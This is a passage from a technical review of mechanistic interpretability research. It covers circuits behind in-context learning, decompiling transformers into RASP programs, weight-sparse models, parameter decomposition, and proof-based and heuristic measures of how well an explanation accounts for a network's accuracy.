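To check that the proposed parts work together, Gao and Gao hand-set the weights of a small transformer with three attention layers and no MLPs. The first layer contains the writers and the repeat detector, the second gathers the repeat signal, and the third contains the readers. On prompts with repeated labels, the margin was 0.83 nats. Removing the detector sent just over half of the readers' attention to the sink and lowered the margin to 0.39. Adding the gate signal back raised the margin to 0.84. Like the network that Smolensky and colleagues built, this one shows that the design is sufficient. The network's input already contains the class of each sentence, so the network does not have to recognise complaints.

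They also trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. Each sentence had three words that shared one hidden class, and every prompt had new labels. The network learned to store classes with labels and to look them up, using only one or two readers. But it did not develop a gate in any of six training runs, whether all or only some of the training prompts had repeated labels. Looking up the label was always correct in this data, so a gate that suppressed the lookup would not have helped.

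In a third version of the data, the right label was unpredictable whenever the example labels did not repeat. Four of five runs learned the task, and a gate appeared in all four. The margin was about 9 nats with repeated labels and about 2 without. In one run, pushing the activations of prompts with repeated labels towards "no repeats" lowered the margin from 9.1 to 0.7, while a random push of the same size lowered it only to 7.0. The push did not work fully in both directions in any run, so the gate direction is probably only part of the signal.

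This is good evidence that penalising unwarranted retrieval can produce a gate. Gao and Gao suggest that pretrained models have a gate for the same reason, since most ordinary text does not contain lists of labelled examples. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying a large model's training data.

### Failed predictions and scope

Gao and Gao report several wrong predictions, including the formula's predictions for longer prompts. They expected that fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many examples, where a bias towards the last label is harmful, would strengthen the brakes. After 400 steps, the brakes were no stronger than in a version fine-tuned on prompts with few examples, while the damage from removing the readers had roughly tripled in both versions. They also predicted that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3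 to 0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. They expected the brakes' combined effect to grow steadily with model size in Qwen3, but it was smaller at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion.

They limit their claims to tasks with short sentences, two classes, mostly single-token labels and up to twelve examples. The account excludes instruction following, long tasks and prompts that require the model to distinguish many classes. They found the same types of parts in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters but did not test larger ones.

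### Reasoning through an unstated country

In Gao and Gao's task, the prompt links the new sentence's class to a label. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that involve an extra step, such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai,". The answer is "Beijing", the capital of Shanghai's country, but the prompt never mentions a country. A model could learn to go straight from a city to a capital, or it could identify the country first.

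To distinguish these possibilities, Hong and colleagues patched activations between prompts with different tasks. One prompt pairs places with telephone codes and ends with "Oshawa", a city in Canada. The other pairs cities with capitals and ends with "Florence". When they patched the output of two neighbouring heads in layer 24 of Gemma-2-27B from the first prompt into the second, the model gave substantial probability to "Ottawa". Ottawa was not the answer to either prompt, so the patch cannot simply have carried over a finished answer. This suggests that these heads pass on something equivalent to "Canada", which later layers turn into a capital.

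In a larger test, they patched from prompts about universities and telephone codes into prompts about cities and capitals. The capital of the first prompt's country rose into the top ten predictions at least 73% of the time, and to first place more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. This is strong evidence that the two heads carry information about the country, although the patch often didn't determine the final answer.

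Deeper heads appear to determine whether the answer should be a capital or a telephone code. Their outputs were similar for prompts with the same type of answer, even after the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that no city was paired with the right capital. These heads therefore seem to represent the type of answer rather than the relation between city and capital.

The number of examples affected the two-step route. With 20 examples, patching the two heads had a large effect, but with two examples the other country's capital often stayed around rank 1,000. Even with very few examples, the heads' outputs differed somewhat between countries. This makes sense because the model learned in training that Oshawa is in Canada. It has to infer from the prompt that the country matters and which fact about the country to give.

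Gemma-2-2B was much less accurate and had what Hong and colleagues call a "weak and noisy" version of the same mechanism. They suggest that larger models separate and use hidden concepts better. Two models from one family are too few to establish a general trend with size, and Gao and Gao found every part of their simpler circuit in a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

The paper's results on numerical concepts come from two-layer transformers trained from scratch, not from Gemma. In one task, every example adds the same unstated number *k*, as in "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", where the answer is 6. Hong and colleagues averaged the second attention layer's output for each value of *k* to get a task vector. More than 99.9% of the variation between these vectors lay along a single line, with the vectors ordered by *k*. Moving the activations part of the way from the vector for the smallest *k*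 towards the vector for the largest usually made the network add an intermediate number. In a second task, the network had to continue points around a circle of unstated radius. Two dimensions held 94–97% of the variation between task vectors, and moving between the vectors changed the radius of the network's output. The experiments show that the networks use a simple internal scale for the hidden number, but they don't show how attention calculates *k* from the examples.

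### Combining examples before reading them

Language models use function vectors, which Todd and others introduced in 2024, for many tasks. A function vector is built from the outputs of certain attention heads at the last token of a prompt, averaged over many prompts for the same task. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task. The vector shows that the model has summarised the task at that position, but not how it did so.

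Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced the information flow behind in-context learning in Gemma-2 2B. They used five tasks, including copying a word, capitalising it, naming a country's capital and putting a verb into the past tense. They first mapped which positions in the prompt need to send information to which others, rather than starting with individual heads. To cut a connection between two positions, they replaced the keys and values passing along it with ones from a prompt of random words, in every layer and head at once.

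The simplest route processes each example separately, sending information from its input to its output, and the last token then collects information from all the outputs. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks when all other connections between examples were cut, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capitals. Letting examples pass information to later ones restored at least 90% of the full accuracy on all five tasks with ten examples. The circuits chosen for the 2B model also recovered at least 90% in the 9B and 27B models. Most of this exchange between examples happens in the lower half of the network, before the last token collects the result. Most of the heads that make up the function vector belong to that final step.

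The exchange between examples became more important when some were ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so that example fits both the past-tense task and simple copying. With seven such examples out of ten, the full model was 95% accurate, while the version that treated examples separately fell to 56% and mostly copied the word. Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the model uses the clear examples to interpret the ambiguous ones, or changes how it represents the clear ones in response to the ambiguous ones. The results favoured the second explanation. Patching the outputs of the ambiguous examples hardly affected accuracy, but patching those of the clear examples reduced it sharply, even when the replacements came from a prompt containing only clear examples. The clear examples seem to carry a stronger or altered signal when they follow ambiguous ones, and this signal overrides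 the tendency to copy.

The collecting step also differs from Gao and Gao's readers. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or queries in this step with ones from different words in the same task, and accuracy barely changed, so the last token does not select examples by their similarity to the new input. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks require different information. Choosing between "foo" and "bar" requires identifying which examples share the new sentence's class, while a model naming a capital can use the same relation from every example, whichever country it mentions.

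### The same heads from one example to ten

A circuit could also change as the prompt gets longer, with the model relying on different heads once there are enough examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tests this on the patterns ABA and ABB, which Li and Webb also used. It studies a three-stage circuit proposed by Yang and colleagues. Symbol abstraction heads replace the tokens in the examples with variables such as A and B. Symbolic induction heads then predict the next variable in the pattern, and retrieval heads find the token that the variable stands for in the current line.

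In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy on ABA rises from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. Wessel measured the causal effect of every attention head at several numbers of examples in this range. The heads with the largest effects at each stage stayed mostly the same as examples were added, while their effects grew by up to eight times. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1-8B and noisier in Qwen 3-4B, where the ranking of the top heads changed more.

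Wessel then patched head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one or none. Prompts with no examples favour neither rule, so accuracy on these prompts measures how often the patch makes the model follow ABA.

| Outputs patched into Gemma 2-2B | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 17% |
| Symbol abstraction heads | – | 20% |
| Symbolic induction heads | 31% | 71% |
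| Retrieval heads | 18% | 67% |
| All stages | 56% | 88% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 0.5% | 9% |

In the main experiment, the two prompts shared the tokens needed for the answer, so part of the improvement could come from carrying over the answer. Wessel argues that carrying it over would have given the full 99%, but an incomplete transfer could also fall short. Better evidence comes from patching between prompts with no tokens in common. Patching only the symbolic induction heads still raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 23% with no examples, and from 17% to 54% with one. In Llama, with one example, it worked as well as patching between prompts with shared tokens. These heads evidently carry some information about the rule that does not depend on the specific tokens, though in Gemma and Qwen some of what they carry does.

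Wessel also built a function vector for each rule *r* by adding up the average outputs of 29 heads on prompts with ten examples:

$$v_r=\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}\left[a_h\mid\text{rule }r\right]$$

With no examples in the prompt, adding 25 times this vector at layer 12 raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. When Wessel ablated the retrieval heads while adding the vector, accuracy fell to 13%, so the vector supplies the rule but the model still needs those heads to find the right token. Ablating the symbolic induction heads reduced accuracy to 65% on ABA and made no difference on ABB, which suggests that the vector can mostly replace their output.

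Multiplying the vector by 25 weakens this comparison. At its original size, the vector raised accuracy only to 2%. The enlarged vector may push the network into states it doesn't reach by itself, which is the problem Grant and colleagues described. The patching results are more informative on this point because they use outputs the heads actually produced, although the network may still combine them in unusual ways when it processes the receiving prompt.

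Wessel concludes that examples amplify a circuit already in the weights. In one sense this has to be true, since the weights don't change when the model processes a prompt. The finding that the model uses largely the same heads with one example as with ten is more informative, because it could have used different ones.

### Inputs to the named heads and untested prompts

Gao and Gao's explanation begins after the model has recognised the class of the new sentence, so it does not cover how the model recognises "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" as a complaint. They tested 640 heads in Qwen's first 20 layers at the last arrow, and removing any one of 636 of them changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. No small group of heads stood out, but removing all the unnamed heads in those layers together reduced the margin by 0.29 nats with rare-word labels.

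This omission affects which rules the circuit can learn. The model never learned rules based on the third letter of a word, however many examples it saw, and Gao and Gao could not find that property in its activations with a linear probe. When they wrote the class into the activations by hand for another rule the model had failed to learn, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The later parts of the circuit can use such a class when it is present in the activations, so predicting what the model can learn from a prompt requires explaining the earlier layers.

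The other traces also leave parts of the computation unexplained. Hong and colleagues use patching to show that two heads pass on a country, but they don't show how the model retrieves the fact that Oshawa is in Canada. Bakalova and colleagues say that they do not interpret MLPs or individual heads. Wessel compares ABA with ABB and therefore misses components that play the same role in both rules. Wessel thinks these components may explain the gap between 88% and 99%.

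Changing the prompts can also reveal components that the original trace missed. When Gao and Gao used meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", Qwen's margin averaged 5.40 nats when the examples were labeled correctly and 0.35 nats when the labels were swapped. Half the sum of these margins, about 2.9 nats, measures the effect of the examples, and half the difference, about 2.5 nats, measures the effect of the words' meanings. The circuit they had found with invented labels lost 2.16 of the 2.9 nats. Recovering them took the 110 extra heads, most of which had barely mattered with invented labels, and the effect of word meaning still came largely from outside the circuit. In Bakalova and colleagues' experiments, the punctuation between inputs and outputs carried essential information about the task only when the examples were ambiguous. Cutting the connections through the punctuation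 then lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%.

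## Recovering readable programs and circuits from weights

An explanation built from experiments on one kind of prompt may miss components that matter on another, as Gao and Gao's first circuit did. Several groups therefore try to turn the weights themselves into something a person can read. Some translate or take apart an existing network. Others train or write a new network that is easier to read, but their findings apply to existing networks only if both work the same way.

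### RASP and a program for copying

RASP is a small programming language, introduced by Weiss and colleagues in 2021, whose operations correspond to the steps of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a dialect with four main operations:

- `select` scores pairs of positions by comparing a variable at one with a variable at the other, as queries and keys do.
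- `aggregate` converts the scores into weights with softmax and averages another variable, as a head does with values.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` converts a variable into logits.

In one of their tasks, the network reads a list of different numbers, such as 7 3 9, and has to write the list again after a separator. Slightly simplified, the program is:

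```
previous = aggregate(select(key position == query position - 1), token)
next     = aggregate(select(key's previous == query's token), token)
logits   = project(next)
```

Once the network has written 7 3, the second line finds a position where `previous` is 3. That position holds the 9, so the program outputs 9. Extra instructions handle the start and end of the list. The program is the two-layer induction head written as code, and Huang and colleagues' method extracted it automatically from a trained transformer.

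### Decompiling a trained transformer

The PSL compiler turned a program into weights. Decompilation goes in the opposite direction, in three stages.

1. **Reparametrise.** The numbers in a query or key have no obvious meaning by themselves. But if *E* is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and *Q* and *K* are a first-layer head's query and key matrices, then the product

$$A=E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE$$

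has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the attention score between two tokens. Huang and colleagues do the same for every path through the network. The resulting program computes exactly what the network does, provided that a linear function can replace layer normalisation. It can be enormous. A one-layer network with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer becomes about 16 million.

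2. **Prune.** They train gates that remove as many inputs to each operation as possible while keeping the program's predictions close to the network's. For the task of finding the most common character in a string, the 56 lines and the 16 million lines both shrank to three.

3. **Replace matrices with primitives.** Where possible, they swap each remaining matrix for a standard one, such as "same token" or "one position earlier", and check that the predictions still match. They treat the MLPs similarly. If no standard operation fits, a person has to interpret the matrix or study sample inputs and outputs.

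Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network gets every output right. Match accuracy is the share on which the program makes all the same predictions as the network, including its mistakes. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, and they keep the shortest program that qualifies. If a network were right on 99% of inputs, a program with 90% match accuracy would be right on 89–91%.

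The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested for match accuracy on inputs of up to 150. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Task accuracy, up to 50 tokens | Task accuracy, 101–150 tokens | Program matches on at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 2, 1 | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 4, 4 | 100% | 0% | No |
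| Sorting | 1, 1 | 97.8% | 100% | Yes |
| Whether the number of 1s is even | 4, 4 | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 4, 2 | 50% | 0% | No |
| Brackets nested up to 4 deep | 1, 2 | 100% | 98.3% | Yes |
| Brackets nested up to 3 deep | 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | No |

The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks for which some network generalised to longer inputs, and on none of the other three. Networks generalised on 14 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), and the method worked on nine of those 14. In the other five, a linear function could not replace layer normalisation.

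Huang and colleagues argue that networks which generalise to longer inputs tend to run short programs, so a failure to decompile other networks reflects those networks rather than a flaw in the method. The results support this tendency, but with exceptions. The method failed on the network for brackets up to three deep, which was perfect at every length, although it worked for depths of two, four and twelve. When they repeated the training with ten random seeds per task, the method also succeeded on some networks that did not generalise and failed on some that did. The need for linear layer normalisation could be a serious obstacle for hidden structure in particular, because much of the adding up of evidence in Mohammadpour and Franke's networks happened in layer normalisation.

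Decompilation may help with the problem of rival explanations. Ten networks trained to find the most common character had seven different pruned graphs among them, but all ten decompiled to the same program, because a program does not specify which layer or head carries out each step.

This method explains existing networks that were trained in the ordinary way, but Huang and colleagues have not applied it to a language model. The bracket tasks come closest to hidden structure, because the current depth never appears in the text. For brackets up to four deep, the program averages over all the tokens so far to get the fractions that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, these are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The start marker occurs only once, so its fraction shows how much one token counts. Opening brackets exceed closing ones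 by 1/4, or one token, so the depth is 1. An MLP step then allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four and a closing bracket if it is above zero. These rules are the same in every sequence, so the network infers only the current depth. None of the tasks has a hidden rule that changes from prompt to prompt.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

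They compared circuits on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that kept the loss at a target level when every other component was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

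The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One MLP neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends from the last position to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the last position.

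Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the context and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The prediction held, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is good evidence for the explanation, since nobody had used long lists to find the circuit. The decompiled bracket program avoids the mistake because it compares its averages with the start marker's fraction, which shrinks at the same rate.

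Their closest example to in-context inference is a circuit that tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its initial value. When the name occurs again, a later head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type. This mechanism closely resembles an induction head. The assignment in the prompt shows the type explicitly, so the network does not have to infer a hidden rule.

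These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their circuits readable. Even on simple tasks, they spent about a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand.

A weight-sparse transformer is a more readable substitute for a dense one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code ends in a colon had a weaker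 effect. The two models evidently share some information in a form the bridges can translate, but the tests don't show that the dense model computes it with the same circuit.

### Explaining single weights

A readable circuit covers only one task, but the same weight can be used in many. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when each weight matters across all the text a model might see. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each expressing a condition on the surrounding tokens.

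To score a function *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except where *f* applied:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\varnothing}-L_0}$$

Here *L₀* is the original loss, *L₍∅₎* is the loss without the weight, and *L₍f₎* is the loss with the weight restored only where *f* applies. The inverse is the recovery computed with the weight restored only where *f* does not apply. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse.

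Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only at the positions where the function *f* applies lowers the loss to 2.002, for a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it only at all other positions lowers the loss to 2.009, for an inverse of 0.1. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically.

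In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had descriptions that passed reliably on new text. The rate was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in a dense model of the same design, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. The sparse models are clearly more readable by this measure, but at least 85% of their sampled nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Even a passing description gives only the conditions under which a weight matters, such as text near "called" or "shouted", and not what the weight contributes there.

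### Splitting weight matrices into parts

Parameter decomposition avoids retraining by splitting the weight matrices of an existing network into simple parts that add up to the original:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each part responds to one direction, *v₍c₎*, in its input and writes one direction, *u₍c₎*, to its output. A matrix can be split into such parts in many ways, and the method looks for a split in which the network needs only a few parts on any given input.

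In stochastic parameter decomposition, a small auxiliary network gives each part an importance between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1. A part with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, and one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere between. If the output hardly changes, the original network did not need the low-importance parts on that input.

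Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tested this on an induction head. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head per layer, on sequences in which a marker token appears once at a random position and again at the end. The network had to predict the token that followed the first marker. The decomposition recovered the two expected steps of an induction head.

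The query and key matrices in both layers and the value matrix in the first layer each needed only one part. The second layer's value matrix had 11 parts, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because the matrix has to carry enough information to distinguish 128 tokens.

The decomposed network reproduced the original's output almost exactly, but its attention in the first layer differed. The KL divergence between the two networks' attention distributions, a measure of how much they differ, was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. Training scored only the final prediction, so the decomposition may have changed attention at positions that don't affect that prediction. This would be acceptable for explaining the final prediction, but not for explaining everything the network computes.

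Random ablations can also miss parts that the model needs. Suppose two supposedly unneeded parts add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one shifts the logit by 3. Scaling each by an independent random number between 0 and 1 shifts it by only 1 on average. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore search during training for the most damaging ablations. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they found parts with specific roles, such as attending to the previous token. These parts often extend across several attention heads. The two circuits they describe in detail handle gendered pronouns and closing brackets, and neither task requires the model to infer a rule from examples.

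*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which is closer to the earlier studies of in-context behaviour, revisits an induction head in GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John. At the second "John", the head attends to "went", the word after the first "John". The decomposition traced this mostly to a query part for names and a key part for tokens that follow a name, and editing both removed the attention pattern. This gives more detail than a list of heads. However, "and" also follows a name in this sentence, so these two parts as described can't explain why the head attends to "went" rather than "and". Some other part presumably carries the identity of "John".

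### Networks small enough to plot

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, make a transformer's whole computation visible by limiting every internal vector to two numbers. They train the model from scratch, with one layer, one attention head and a small MLP. Its input is a sequence of digits and plus signs, and at each plus sign it has to output the most recent even digit. After 5 3 8 7 +, for example, it should output 8.

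In the trained network, the even numbers are well separated in the plane, the odd numbers are bunched together, and the plus sign is far from both. The vectors for the eight positions form a ladder, which lets the network distinguish recent tokens from older ones. The queries for the plus sign are near the keys for even numbers, so the head attends to even numbers, and position makes it favour the most recent one. The value it copies from that number moves the vector towards the region where the output layer predicts the same number.

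The plots come from a network that learned the task, but it is a substitute chosen because it is small, and a network with hundreds of dimensions may use arrangements that are impossible in two. The rule is also the same in every sequence, and the prompt only determines which number to retrieve.

### Writing weights with a language model

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model agent set a transformer's weights by writing code. The agent sees the network's accuracy and revises the code, but it isn't allowed to train the network. Using Claude Opus 5.5, they ran this twice on each of 13 algorithmic tasks, and all 26 runs produced a network that scored 100% on 2,000 new examples. The smallest accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. They also tried four language tasks,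 such as classifying sentiment, and the method clearly beat a simple baseline on three of them.

The networks mostly implement known algorithms. The network for greatest common divisors repeatedly replaces a pair (*A*, *B*) with (|*A* − *B*|, min(*A*, *B*)). Starting from (12, 8), this gives (4, 8), (4, 4) and (0, 4), so the answer is 4.

To check that the networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had the language model describe each one in at most 200 words, then gave a fresh session the description and the task and asked it to rebuild the network. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were 100% accurate, but this is weak evidence by itself because a capable model might solve the task without the description. The networks' size is more informative. On average, networks built with the description had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, and networks built without it had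 2,043 times as many.

These networks don't explain how any existing network works. The agent also knows each task's rule in advance and writes it into the weights, so the results don't show whether the agent could write a network that infers a rule from its prompt, as Smolensky and colleagues' network does.

The wider idea of having a language model read and edit weights comes from Takehi and colleagues, who used GPT-6 Astra. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated their study with Claude Opus 5.5, more attempts, and grading rules fixed beforehand. This replication tests whether a language model can explain an existing network from its weights, but it does not test Mehta and colleagues' method.

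Claude received the middle layers of three small language models that predict text one character at a time. In all 15 runs, its answer included the attention head that Kundu had measured as a copying head. But it said in every run that the training text was English, although one model had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters. Claude could recognise a familiar circuit in the weights, but its answers about the training text apparently came from prior expectations.

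Both studies also had a language model improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. In the original study, GPT-6 Astra traced the repetition to one internal direction and removed it, which raised the score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the other study, Claude changed only the output stage, making the choice of tokens more random and adjusting the scores of two tokens, and raised the test score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. Since two such different edits fixed the same problem, a successful repair does not by itself show that the editor found the cause.

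## Measuring how much of a model remains unexplained

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted how many weights had a reliable description, but these descriptions may not explain why the network succeeds. Two other groups work from the weights and ask how well an explanation accounts for a network's accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, uses an explanation to estimate the accuracy.

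Both groups work with networks that carry out one fixed task, such as finding the largest number in a list. Neither has applied its measure to a network that infers hidden structure from its prompt.

### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

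The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in the list 10 3 12 7 the 12 gets about 92% of the attention. The order of the list hardly matters.

A proof guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least some bound *b*. It combines a general argument about networks of this design with a calculation on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness by the ratio of *b* to the true accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the network.

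The "cubic" proof, whose length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, checks only lists with at most three different numbers. Apart from small effects of position, the network's output on 10 3 12 7 is a weighted average of its outputs on 10 10 12 7 and 3 3 12 7. If 12 scores highest in both of those outputs, it also scores highest in their average. Shorter proofs check pairs of numbers. They rely on the finding that attention rises with a number's size and barely depends on the last number in the list. For numbers well below the maximum, they assume that the head copies whichever one would most favor a wrong answer.

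| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It also works on longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, it guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes, while brute force would have taken about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

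### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table shows how many unexplained numbers each proof takes from the network. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 logits for each of 16.8 million lists, or about a billion entries. The cubic proof uses three 64 × 64 tables, for attention scores, copying and the direct route from the last token to the output, plus two small tables for position. Together they have 12,800 entries, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. The explanation covers how the tables combine but not why their entries have the values they do.

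The network has 8,320 weights, fewer than the number of unexplained entries in the cubic proof. Even the lowest count in the table is about half the number of weights. The measure is therefore useful for comparing proofs of the same network, but it is a poor guide to how close an explanation is to complete.

Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter and to have looser bounds, because a more compressed description usually loses information. But among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter when the explanation fitted the network better, so at a fixed length the bound gives some indication of how faithful the explanation is. For example, the simplified attention scores keep mainly one pattern, in which the score depends on the size of the number attended to. That pattern was on average about 620 times stronger than the next one, and networks where this ratio was higher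 tended to get tighter bounds from the same proof.

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the check on the copying step. They say this is partly because they do not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 entries.

### Why small errors loosen the bound

A proof has to hold whatever the unexplained parts do, so it is like an ablation that sets them to their worst possible values instead of their averages.

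Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and an explanation leaves 100 errors that can each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 1. Without a proof that they are unrelated, the researcher has to allow for a total of 10 and count the answer as wrong.

Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy they could guarantee became trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

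Some of the looseness is avoidable. Suppose two components both depend on the largest number in the list. They add 6 and −4 to the lead when that number is 40, and 1 and 1 when it is 50, so the total is always 2. Taking each component's minimum separately gives 1 − 4 = −3, which is too low because those two values never occur together. Adding the second component's average for each number to the first component before taking any minimum gives the correct total of 2. This change raised the sub-cubic bound from 35% to 70%.

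These networks had only one layer, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about them. The researchers planned to extend the method to transformers with an MLP, trained on modular addition.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) compares the difficulty to the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are 0, but that is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern. ARC proposes similarly treating the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has identified a connection. In the example with 100 errors, the researcher would allow for a total error of about 1 instead of 10, but a later discovery could overturn that estimate.

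Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied this idea to a transformer that finds the largest number in a list. ARC reports that the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. The estimates and bounds are not quite comparable, because Wu estimated the average probability of the right answer on lists without repeated numbers, and because an estimate, unlike a proven bound, guarantees nothing.

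ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks released in January 2026, defines an explanation of a trained network as a "mechanistic estimate" of its loss, or in practice of its accuracy. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure instead of generalised from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that has 2ⁿ possible inputs and whose average output is initially estimated to be 0. Suppose the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs tried. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the network's structure yet gives a reason to expect the same output from the other inputs.

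To judge an estimate, ARC compares it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is *p*, testing the network on *N* random inputs gives an expected squared error of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

If a model's accuracy is 95.3%, an estimate from 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to match or beat that error with the same amount of computation as those 10,000 runs. The error has to be averaged over many similar networks, since one estimate could be close by luck.

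ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most proportional in length to its weights, that makes this possible. As a first attempt, this has a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply state the accuracy. ARC therefore divides the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and requires good estimates for randomly chosen contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(c)-\mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M(c,x)\big]$$

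Here *M* is the network's output, *G* is the estimate, and 1/ε² is the number of samples the same computation would allow. If there are enough possible contexts, a short explanation cannot list all the answers.

### Surprise accounting

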